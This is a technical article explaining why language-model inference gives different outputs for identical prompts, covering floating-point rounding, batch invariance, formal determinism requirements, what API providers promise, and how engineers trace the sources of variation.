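# Determinism and reproducibility of neural network inference

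## Why rounding can change a language model's answer

Inference is the running of a trained neural network to produce an output. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling switched off, although the weights set in training stay fixed during inference and nothing in the network's mathematics involves chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt and no sampling produced 80 different texts.

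A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but occasionally it reverses the ranking of two candidate words. The rest of the answer then builds on whichever word the model chose.

### From prompt to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It has a fixed vocabulary of them; Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give sizes from 32,000 to 152,000. For a given prompt the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit marks a more likely continuation. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. In symbols, if x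 is the prompt and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are the tokens so far, the network f computes the logits for step t as

zₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick the next token, always takes the one with the highest logit. It is also called temperature zero, after a more general method that picks tokens at random. In that method, the software divides every logit z(v) by a number T, the temperature, and draws token v with probability proportional to exp(z(v)/T). A small T puts nearly all the probability on the top token, and at T = 0 the software skips the draw and takes that token.

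The random draws come from a generator whose whole sequence depends on one starting number, the seed, so reusing the seed reproduces the draws. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect, and any remaining variation must come from the logits.

### What the server computes

Servers run these models on GPUs, processors with many cores that work side by side. A program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication, is a kernel, and a single pass through the network launches a long series of kernels. Most of what they do is multiply and add. TinyLlama, the model of 1.1 billion parameters on which Du and colleagues ran most of their tests, computes each logit in its last layer as a sum of 2,048 products:

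z(v) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈.

Here the h's are the numbers the earlier layers produced for the current position, and the w's are the weights for token v. Engineers call summing many numbers a reduction, and the order in which a kernel adds them the reduction order.

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt at once, since every token is already available. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, since each depends on the one before. Both phases rely on attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the computation for the current one. Attention uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, which the server stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Attention derives weights from the keys and uses them to add up the values, so a long conversation means long sums in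 attention too.

A server usually groups several users' requests into a batch and processes them in one pass, so that the GPU reads the model's weights from memory only once for all of them. The number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is.

### Numbers with a limited supply of digits

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in base two. Each has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. NVIDIA's white paper on floating-point arithmetic gives the example of −192, which equals −1 × 2⁷ × 1.5. The computer stores a minus sign, the exponent 7 and the fraction 0.5, since the leading 1 is implied. The exponent lets one format cover very large and very small values, while the length of the fraction limits how finely the format can distinguish nearby values.

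Inference uses several number formats. FP32 takes 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 each take 16, which halves the memory. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, and so nearly the same range, but a shorter fraction than FP16. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two 8-bit layouts and recommends one of them, E4M3, for a model's weights and intermediate values.

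| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step from 1 to the next number | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 57,344 |

The gap between adjacent floating-point values doubles at each power of two. In BF16, the next value after 1 is 1.0078125, while values from 16 to 32 are 0.125 apart. A number that falls between two values rounds to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 1.00012, which FP32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004 and which FP16 and BF16 both store as 1.

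### Why the order of addition matters

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). The computer rounds after every step, and different groupings round different intermediate results.

Take an imaginary machine that keeps three significant digits. It has to add 100 and five copies of 0.4. Suppose it starts from 100 and adds the small numbers in turn. The first step gives 100.4, which needs four digits, so the machine stores 100. The second step starts from 100 again and ends at 100 again, and so do the other three:

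((((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100.

Now suppose it adds the small numbers first. The running total goes 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, and none of these needs more than three digits. Only then does the machine add the 100:

100 + (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 102.

Let this sum be the logit of one token, and let a rival token have a logit of 101. When the machine adds the small numbers first, the token scores 102 and wins. When it starts from the large number, the same token scores 100 and loses. The weights and the prompt are the same in both cases, and every single addition is correctly rounded. (The exact answer is 102. A machine that always started from the large number would be perfectly repeatable and always wrong, so repeatability should not be mistaken for accuracy.)

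The same thing happens in BF16, a real format, when Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, which is more than half a BF16 step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If 1 is added before 0.0027, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same bits for these three numbers, but order still changes the bits for some other triples.

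The three-digit machine exaggerates the problem, because GPU kernels seldom keep a running total in 16 bits. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), kernels for matrix multiplication and attention commonly accumulate in FP32 even when their inputs are 16-bit, so two reduction orders will often disagree only in the last few of the 23 fraction bits. But the kernel then usually rounds its total back to 16 bits for the next operation, which can magnify the disagreement. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, and the halfway point between them is 1.00390625. Suppose one order gives a total of 1.0039061 and another gives 1.0039064. These totals are two FP32 steps apart, but the first rounds to 1 and the second to 1.0078125, which are 65,536 FP32 steps apart. Most totals do not fall so close to a halfway point,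 but a network with dozens of layers and thousands of sums in each has many chances to produce one that does.

Rounding is deterministic. Under the floating-point standard, IEEE 754, the input values, the sequence of operations and the number format together determine the result (IEEE, 2019), so repeating a calculation with all three unchanged gives the same bits. If the output changes while the inputs and format do not, the sequence must have changed. The standard allows this. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* points out that it does not prescribe the order of the partial sums in a dot product, which is the kind of sum that produces a logit.

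Programs change the order of additions to run faster. NVIDIA's white paper compares two ways of adding four products. A simple loop computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, while a parallel method computes (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄) so that two cores can each add a pair at once. Both methods follow the standard, but their results may differ. Changing the number of threads, the parts of a kernel that run in parallel, also changes the grouping. A kernel can still use a fixed grouping. In a later post on its reduction software, NVIDIA describes a fixed tree of additions that gives the same bits on every run if the input, launch settings and GPU stay the same. On live servers they do not all stay the same, and Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation in results to changes in batch size.

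### When a small difference changes the token

Whether a rounding error changes which token ranks first depends on the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits. If rounding lowers the highest logit by 0.01 and raises the second-highest by 0.02, the second-highest overtakes it only if the gap was smaller than 0.03. Errors that move both logits in the same direction offset each other. In the three-digit example, the gap was 1 and the change of order lowered the highest logit by 2. A change of token caused only by such numerical errors is called a token flip.

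Du and colleagues looked for flips by running the same models with greedy decoding in BF16 and in FP16. With deterministic settings, repeated runs within each format were bit-for-bit identical. The condition for a flip is the same whether the disturbance comes from a change of format or from a difference between runs, and their measurements show how uneven the risk is. They put the typical disturbance of a logit at about 0.026. TinyLlama produced different texts in the two formats for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the gap at the measured step was exactly zero because the two best tokens had the same stored score. Where the texts agreed, the median gap was about 5.9, more than 200 times the typical disturbance.

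Coarse number formats make exact ties between logits common. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that may round to the same value. The software's tie-breaking rule then determines which token ranks first, but a slightly different computation may give the other token the higher logit.

Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at a point where two greedy BF16 answers to the same question diverge. In one answer, "know" leads "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the other, "have" leads by 46.65% to 46.64%. These numbers also show why fixing the seed does not guarantee reproducible random sampling. Suppose the software lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, with "know" first, and the seed produces a draw of 0.48. That draw selects "know" in the first case, where "know" covers everything up to 0.4975, but another token in the second, where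 "know" stops at 0.4664.

### How one token changes the rest

After a flip, the two runs no longer have the same input. The chosen token becomes part of the text from which the network computes the next logits, and its key and value go into the KV cache, where attention reads them at every later step. Suppose the two tokens in the three-digit example are "Yes" and "No", at the start of an answer to a question. The run that picked "No" then continues an answer that begins with "No", and its next logits differ from the other run's by as much as the logits for any two different prompts would. The size of this difference has little to do with the rounding that caused the split. The two texts can still reach the same conclusion, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they will.

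Of the 59 TinyLlama problems where the outputs diverged, 24 produced texts of different lengths, in one case 236 tokens apart. The effect on correctness varies with the task. Du and colleagues found that changing the format turned Qwen2.5-3B's final answer from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 19% of the mathematics problems. On a set of programming exercises, the same model wrote token-for-token identical code in only 26.2% of cases, but both versions passed the tests or both failed in 97.6%. Different texts often give the same answer in other words, so a difference in text alone doesn't show whether the answer changed.

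### Who needs the same output twice

Testers need repeatable output to compare scores. Yuan and colleagues warn that if a model's benchmark result changes with the hardware or batch size, it becomes hard to tell a better method from noise. An auditor may want to rerun a logged request to check that the log is genuine, but Du and colleagues point out that a replay done in good faith can fail to reproduce the logged tokens if it uses another number format. A mismatch could therefore come from a swapped model or only from rounding, which is also a problem for regulators who rely on the audit.

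Rounding differences make debugging harder. A fault that appears in one run and disappears in the next is hard to trace, and when small numerical differences are normal, engineers may loosen a failing test until it passes. Thinking Machines argues against this because the difference may come from a real bug. An engineer looking for a bug can often rerun the same batch on the same machine. An auditor may have neither the provider's machine nor a record of which other requests were in the batch, and so needs a much stronger kind of repeatability.

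## Stating exactly what must stay the same between runs

A usable requirement has to list everything that can affect the output, and separate what must stay fixed from what may change. Asking for "the same output for the same input" is ambiguous, because an engineer who reruns a batch counts every request in it as input, while an auditor who replays a logged request counts only that request.

### Everything that can affect a reply

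A notation adapted from Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, writes the output of one request as

y = F(x, s; M, D; B).

Here x is the prompt and s is the seed. M is the model, meaning its weights and the code that defines the network. D is the deployment, meaning the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format and the division of work among GPUs. B is the batch state, meaning everything else happening in the server, including the other requests in the batch, the request's position among them, and any part of the prompt already in the server's KV cache.

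The batch changes during generation because servers admit new requests and drop finished ones between tokens. B therefore stands for the whole history of a request's neighbours, as well as the point where prefill ends and decode begins. Xin and colleagues give the example of a request with 150 tokens. If the server prefills 100 of them and decodes the other 50, attention groups the keys differently than if it prefills all 150, so the reduction order can change even though the text is the same.

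The user picks x and s, and the provider picks M and D. Nobody picks B on a live server, since it depends on what strangers happen to send. Batch invariance is the requirement that B makes no difference:

F(x, s; M, D; B) = F(x, s; M, D; B′) for all B and B′.

"All" includes an empty server, a full one, and neighbouring prompts that nobody has written yet.

### From run-to-run determinism to identical bits on any hardware

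Run-to-run determinism is the weakest level because it holds everything fixed, including B. Writing the output as a function assumes this level, since a function always gives the same value for the same arguments. Some GPU programs break that assumption by using atomic operations, which let each thread add its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on the threads' timing, and the same batch can give different bits. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernels that compute a language model's logits do not use atomic operations for their sums, so servers usually reach this level without special effort.

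Position invariance fixes only the size of the batch. The request may move to another place in it, and the neighbours' content may change. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, define batch invariance for a single kernel in a way that makes the relation between the two levels clear. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes n requests X = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns one result for each. The kernel is batch-invariant if

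xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ, for all n, m, i and j.

Position invariance is the same statement with m = n, so every batch-invariant kernel is also position-invariant. (Zhao and colleagues' own definition of position invariance covers only reordering. A kernel that added the batch's average to every result would satisfy it, so they assume separately that a request's neighbours do not enter its computation.)

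Ordinary matrix multiplication can be position-invariant, meaning that a row's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch, and still give different results when the batch size changes. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that adds four numbers per row on two processors. With one row, each processor adds half of it, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four rows, each processor takes whole rows and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. A row gets the same result in any of the four positions, but going from one row to four changes the grouping. Ring all-reduce, which sums partial results from several GPUs, is not even position-invariant. Gond and colleagues explain that its order of addition depends on where a token sits in the batch.

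Requirements beyond batch invariance let parts of D vary too. When several GPUs share one matrix multiplication, each may compute part of a sum, so the number of GPUs affects how the terms are grouped. Identical output across GPU counts means that F gives the same result for D and D′ whenever they differ only in that number. The strongest level also lets the type of GPU vary. Different types of GPU may run different machine code, so a requirement at this level has to specify the arithmetic, including the order of operations and rounding.

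| Level | What may differ between two runs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | Timing of the GPU's threads | Prompt, seed, model, deployment, whole batch state |
| Position invariance | Also the request's place and its neighbours' content | Prompt, seed, model, deployment, batch size |
| Batch invariance | Also the number of neighbours, their arrival times and the cache | Prompt, seed, model, deployment |
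| Same across GPU counts | Also the number of GPUs that share the model | Prompt, seed, model, GPU type, software, number format |
| Same across hardware | Also the GPU type and the code written for it | Prompt, seed, model, number format, prescribed arithmetic |

Each row of the table also allows every change allowed in the rows above it. The ordering depends on this, because a server could produce the same bits on two GPU types for a request that runs alone, yet produce different bits when the batch changes. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output regardless of the other requests in the batch, the request's position in it and the order of arrival, but explicitly exclude changes of hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs. Every row keeps the number format fixed, because changing the format alone can change the text, as it did for TinyLlama.

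### Why random sampling can be deterministic

Since the seed is one of the inputs, a deterministic server does not have to use greedy decoding. Let R(s, t) be the random number that seed s supplies for token t, and let S be the rule that turns logits and a random number into a token:

yₜ = S(zₜ, R(s, t)).

S is deterministic, so at any fixed temperature the same logits and the same random number give the same token. Greedy decoding doesn't use the random number, but it needs a rule for choosing between tokens tied for the highest logit. Gond and colleagues report that SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary.

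R must not depend on the batch either. If all requests draw from one shared generator, a request that finishes early changes the draws the others get. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving each request its own generator. SGLang computes noise from the seed with a fixed formula and adds it to the logits. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling with the intended probabilities.

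Zhao and colleagues tested their system at temperature 0.6 with seed 42. They ran each of 32 prompts alone and then all 32 in one batch, generating up to eight tokens per prompt. On all three models, every sampled token matched between the two runs, and so did its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it).

A guarantee for one step extends to the whole text by induction. Suppose two runs have the same tokens and the same KV cache so far. If the next step is batch-invariant, both runs compute the same logits, and the same random number selects the same token. Both add the same key and value to the cache, so they start the following step in the same state.

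### A property of pairs of runs

Detecting a breach of determinism requires comparing runs, because any single output is consistent with determinism. Many other software requirements can be checked one run at a time. For example, one log is enough to check whether a reply stayed within a 1,000-token limit. Computer scientists call a requirement that relates several runs a hyperproperty, a term that Clarkson and Schneider coined in 2008.

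Research on computer security already had a definition that fits inference. It divides a program's inputs into low-security ones, which an ordinary user may know, and high-security ones, which must stay hidden from that user. A program satisfies observational determinism if any two runs with the same low-security input look the same to the user. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced a logic called HyperLTL for such statements. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula for observational determinism that amounts to

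∀π ∀π′. (l(π) ↔ l(π′)) → G (o(π) ↔ o(π′)).

The symbols π and π′ stand for two runs, l for the low-security input and o for the output. The double arrow means that both sides agree, and G means "at every step from now on". The formula requires that, for every pair of runs, if the low-security inputs agree at the start, the outputs agree at every step. The high-security input does not appear in the formula, so the requirement also applies to pairs whose high-security inputs differ.

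For a served request, the low-security input is the prompt and the seed, the high-security input is the batch state, and the output is the sequence of tokens. The system is the model and its deployment. With these substitutions, the formula becomes the equation for batch invariance, which requires that other users' requests not affect the reply.

The mapping also exposes a small privacy problem. Clarkson and colleagues give an example of a leaky program that outputs 1 if the secret h is 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. A kernel that uses one reduction order for small batches and another for large ones branches the same way, so its output bits can carry some information about how busy the server was. Batch invariance closes that leak but not the one through timing, because a batch-invariant server may still respond more slowly when it is busy. Another of their programs has a similar timing leak.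 It counts h down to zero before it finishes, so its running time reveals h even though the program satisfies observational determinism.

In a conversation the user supplies input at several points, so it is not enough for two runs to start with the same input. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, use a formula that compares two runs only if their inputs agree throughout. Applied to logged conversations, it will miss some violations, such as when two users get different replies to the same first message and then send different second messages. A better rule for logs is that the outputs must agree for as long as the inputs have agreed.

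### One mismatch refutes it, but matches do not prove it

If two runs have the same prompt, seed, model and deployment but different outputs, batch invariance does not hold. Clarkson and colleagues class observational determinism as a safety hyperproperty, which means that a finite part of finitely many runs is enough to show any violation. Here, two runs up to the first token where they differ are enough.

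Matching runs cannot prove that outputs will always match, because the next batch may change the reduction order. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁵ neighbours of just ten tokens, too many to test, so tests can at best put an upper limit on how often mismatches occur. If we treat the 32 prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test as a random sample, the test rules out a mismatch rate above roughly 9% for each model with 95% confidence, because at that rate all 32 would match only about 5% of the time (0.91³²). This limit applies only to replies of up to eight tokens at the two batch sizes tested. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 matching pairs, and the result would still apply only to typical traffic, not to a batch composed to cause a mismatch.

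A proof has to be based on how the server works. Zhao and colleagues give one, using an induction over tokens like the one above. They assume that every kernel in their system has the invariance they attribute to it, citing Gond and colleagues' work. If any kernel lacks that invariance, the proof does not apply.

Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner point out that a monitor checking a live system for faults within single runs can usually discard each run afterwards, but a monitor for observational determinism has to keep old runs and compare every pair. For 1,000 runs of one prompt, that is 499,500 pairs. If the requirement is bitwise identity, the monitor can instead keep one reference output per prompt and seed and make 999 comparisons, because two outputs that are each identical to the reference are identical to each other. This doesn't work if the requirement is only that logits differ by less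 than 0.01, because two sets of logits can each be that close to the reference and still differ from each other by more than 0.01.

### Bits, tokens, decisions or distributions

The equation for batch invariance does not specify which part of the output y must match. Identical logits at every step give identical tokens if the seed and the sampling rule are also the same. Identical tokens then give identical final decisions. However, two runs can reach the same decision through different tokens, or produce the same tokens from different logits.

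Comparing logits bit by bit is the most sensitive test. It can detect a changed reduction order at any token, while comparing tokens detects it only when the logit gap is small enough for the token to flip. Xin and colleagues compared two variants of one attention kernel that divided up the work differently, and 31 of 32 log-probabilities differed. In another of their experiments, with SGLang in its standard settings, changing the server's load altered the final answer on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Because the setups differed, these figures do not give a ratio of the two tests' sensitivity, but they show how much a comparison of final answers can miss.

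Runs can be compared by their tokens, which are what the user receives. Gond and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then under a load of six requests per second. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end, but after the first difference most had almost no further stretch in common. Two runs can also produce the same tokens while their KV caches differ in the last bits, which can affect later tokens. For this reason, when Gond and colleagues' system checks tokens after generating them, it also replaces the cached values with those from the check.

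For some purposes, only a decision drawn from the text must stay the same, such as the final number in a solution or whether a filter allows or blocks a message. This requirement is much weaker, and in Du and colleagues' programming exercises it was nearly always met even though the code usually differed. It may be enough for reporting a benchmark score, but it is too weak for an auditor checking whether a log is genuine, since another model might well reach the same decision.

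If a service samples tokens without a seed from the user, its outputs will differ even when nothing is wrong. The sensible requirement is that the batch not affect the probabilities of the possible replies. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a program that outputs a secret bit, 0 or 1 at random. It fails observational determinism, but they note that it might be acceptable if 0 and 1 came out equally often. HyperLTL cannot express this condition because it has no probabilities. It can express generalized noninterference, which allows random outputs and requires only that the secret input not affect which outputs are possible. That would demand very little of a language model, because sampling from all tokens at a positive temperature gives every text some probability. Two runs can refute determinism, but testing a requirement on probabilities takes many samples and a statistical test, which still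 has some chance of error.

A complete requirement might read: "On four H100 GPUs running version 0.26.0 of the serving program vLLM in BF16, the server returns the same tokens with bitwise identical log-probabilities whenever it receives the same prompt, of up to 8,000 tokens, and the same seed, whatever other requests it is handling." One pair of runs that meets these conditions but differs in any token or log-probability is enough to show that the server fails the requirement.

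### What API providers promise

Most companies that sell access to models over the internet promise much less. In *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its main interfaces, OpenAI marks the seed parameter as deprecated. It still describes a "best effort to sample deterministically" but states that it does not guarantee determinism. It says that lower temperatures make the output "more focused and deterministic" but makes no special promise for a temperature of zero. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that Responses offers no way to set a seed.

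When OpenAI introduced the seed in 2023, it also began to return a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind a reply. In the notation used here, the fingerprint roughly identifies M and D but contains no information about B. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) includes an example with five requests at temperature zero and the same seed. The five replies have the same fingerprint but include four different texts. The model in that example is long out of date, but Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, warns in more recent documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

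Anthropic states in *Method*, a reference page for its Ruby software, that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0. Devi_Kathirvel, a user of Google's Gemini, reported in *Inconsistent Gemini Output with Identical Input* that two of ten identical requests with an image gave different results at temperature zero. The report contains no promise from Google of deterministic results.

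Cohere's documentation goes furthest, stating that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but it warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. Taken literally, this is a promise of token-level batch invariance as long as the model and deployment stay the same. If two such requests return different tokens, the customer can't show that the promise was broken without knowing that no update happened between them.

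## Finding where the variation comes from

An engineer who runs the server, unlike a customer of an online service, can hold every input fixed and find the cause of a mismatch by elimination. The engineer first repeats a run with everything the same, including the rest of the batch. If the bits match, the engineer changes one factor at a time, comparing the outputs after each change, until the bits differ.

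| What differs between the two runs | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|
| Nothing except timing | Threads that race to add to one total, or data left over from earlier requests |
| The request's place in the batch | A kernel that groups sums differently in different places |
| The neighbours' text, at the same lengths | Neighbours' content that enters the computation |
| The number and length of the neighbours | Kernels that regroup their sums to suit the batch |
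| How the server divides the prompt, or how much of it comes from the cache | Attention that groups keys by when the server processed them |
| GPU type or number, library version, number format | Arithmetic particular to one deployment |

Xin and colleagues built a set of 26 such tests. Two repeat the same batch, fourteen change the other requests in the batch, four move the request to another row, and six change how much of its prompt comes from the cache. Each test compares the bits of the first 16 log-probabilities at temperature zero, so it can detect a change even when the tokens stay the same. In longer comparisons, both runs have to process the same text, because one differing token changes the input, and therefore the logits, at later steps. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, therefore feeds both runs the same tokens instead of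 letting each continue from its own choices.

The tools can mislead. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that in tests of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, the command for erasing the cache reported success but left the cache intact. The tests revealed this only because the server also reports how many prompt tokens it took from the cache. Asking llama.cpp for the five most likely tokens instead of one also changes the last bits of the reported log-probabilities, although the logits stay the same, so both runs in a comparison should ask for the same number.

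### Threads that race to add

In the Thinking Machines post, Horace He argues that what he calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis misses the main cause of the variation. According to this common explanation, outputs vary because a GPU's threads finish in a different order each time, and the order of addition affects the rounding. The first test in the table checks this directly, since only the timing differs between the two runs.

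Timing can affect a sum only if the kernel uses atomic additions, which add values to a shared total in whatever order the threads finish. Cankaya lists several things that make this order unpredictable, including which threads are waiting for memory, the state of the cache, and the chip's clock speed, which drops when the chip gets hot.

Inference kernels rarely need atomic additions, because there are usually many sums to compute at once. With 500 lists to add up, each core can take whole lists and add each one in a fixed order. If there are too few lists to keep the cores busy, the kernel can cut a list of 100 numbers into five groups of 20, let five cores add one group each, and then combine the five subtotals in a fixed order, regardless of which core finishes first. Like Gond and colleagues, Thinking Machines finds no atomic additions in a typical forward pass, meaning one run of the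 network from input to logits. In training, however, a common attention kernel uses them in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. Cankaya tested complete models in vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, mostly with texts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU type, software, number format and division of work among GPUs were fixed, even on different physical A100 GPUs rented from two companies.

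Some models with weights stored as integers were the exception. Cankaya found the cause by changing one component at a time in Qwen3 8B. A version compressed with AWQ gave identical results on every run, and so did one compressed with GPTQ, as long as vLLM used its Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, vLLM fell back on the ExLlama kernel, and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. ExLlama's source code contains atomic additions in the step that turns the integers back into floating-point numbers (dequantisation). Cankaya also traced the variation in Kimi-K2-Thinking to its dequantisation. The old explanation is correct for a few kernels, so the first test is worth running even though most models pass it.

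### A deterministic server with unpredictable users

Thinking Machines argues that users can get different answers from a server that returns identical outputs for identical inputs, because the server's input includes the whole batch, not only the user's request. The load sets the batch size, and kernels group their sums differently depending on that size, so the result looks random to a user who can't see the load.

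Thinking Machines showed the effect in a second matrix test by multiplying the first row of a 2,048-row matrix by another matrix, first alone and then together with the other 2,047 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25, and running the script again gave the same difference. The difference is this large because the test uses large numbers. Each result is a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million in size, and running totals can reach about a billion, where adjacent FP32 values are 64 apart. The effect isn't specific to GPUs, and Thinking Machines expects it on servers that run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips too.

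By this argument, outputs vary only if the kernel's results depend on the batch size and the batch size changes. A server that handles requests one at a time keeps the batch size fixed, so its users should get the same output when they repeat a request. *Same Request, Different Answer* confirms this for llama.cpp and vLLM. The experiment ran 80 multi-turn tool-calling tasks twice in each of ten configurations, without reusing cached prompts between requests. None of the 800 repetitions differed in any token or log-probability.

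### How the batch regroups a sum

The batch affects matrix multiplication in two ways. The kernel normally cuts the output matrix into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. Thinking Machines gives the example of an output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128. An H100 has up to 132 cores, but this output has only 64 tiles, so only 64 cores have work. To occupy the rest, the kernel can use split-K, where K is the length of the sums. It cuts every sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the subtotals. The batch determines the number of rows in the matrix, which helps determine whether the kernel splits its sums and into how many parts.

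The batch size also affects which circuits do the adding. Tensor cores are parts of a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers with a single instruction, and the hardware fixes the order of addition within each instruction. Cankaya explains that on an A100, one BF16 instruction adds 16 products in two groups of eight. Other instructions group the products differently. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on a batch of 32, so the software picks a smaller one. For a single request, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores.

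Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a network within a reasonable range. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector by its root mean square, which requires a sum of squares. When there are too few rows to occupy every core, the kernel may split each row's sum among several cores, as in Zhao and colleagues' four-number example. With enough rows, each core sums whole rows, so going from 200 rows to 2,000 doesn't change how each row is summed. Tests should therefore include very small batches, where the kernel may split rows.

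In decode, attention processes one new token per request but may sum over thousands of stored keys and values. When the batch has few requests, the kernel splits the KV cache into pieces for different cores, a method called split-KV. It might split a request with 1,000 keys into four pieces of 250, or into two pieces of 500 on a busier server. According to Xin and colleagues, FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, sets both the number of pieces and its tile width based on the batch.

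### Where prefill ends and the cache begins

The grouping of keys can also change while the number of requests stays the same. Servers often cut a long prompt into chunks and prefill them one after another. With prefix caching, they also keep the keys and values of earlier prompts so a new request starting with the same text can skip that part of prefill. In both cases, attention uses some cached keys and some new ones.

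Thinking Machines works through a case with 80 cached keys, 48 new ones and a kernel that processes keys in blocks of 32. If the kernel treats the two groups separately, the cached keys fill two blocks and half of a third:

1–32, 33–64, 65–80.

The new keys fill one block and half of another:

81–112, 113–128.

That makes five blocks. If the server had processed all 128 keys together, there would have been four:

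1–32, 33–64, 65–96, 97–128.

Keys 81 to 96 share a block with keys 97 to 112 in the first case and with keys 65 to 80 in the second. The subtotals therefore cover different groups of keys, even though the text is identical. A kernel can avoid the problem by writing the new keys into the cache before it forms any blocks.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested these routes separately on one H200 GPU, with two small models in vLLM and SGLang. To compare prefill with decode, they generated a reply token by token, had a second copy of the server prefill the prompt and the reply so far, and compared the logits for the same position. The table gives the number of pairs whose logits were all bit-identical.

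| Server and model | Batch | Prompt chunks | Prefill against decode | Cached prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Llama3.1-8B | 156 of 296 | 50 of 90 | 59 of 384 | 4 of 14 |
| vLLM, Gemma3-4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Gemma3-4B | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode with Triton attention, Llama3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |

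The last row is the most useful for diagnosis. In that setting, SGLang passed every batch and chunk test but almost never produced the same bits in prefill as in decode, so an engineer who varied only the batch would have wrongly concluded that it was deterministic.

Caches can also make a deterministic server look random, because they carry data from one run into the next. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports two passes through the 80 tasks on Qwen2.5-7B with four-bit weights and prefix caching on. The passes differed on 31 tasks, although the requests came one at a time in the same order. The cause was a second cache in llama.cpp, which is on by default and stores whole conversations in main memory. For each new prompt, the program picks the stored conversation with the longest matching beginning, so the second pass reused data left by the first. With this second cache off, the passes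 differed only on the first task in the sequence, which the first pass had started with an empty cache.

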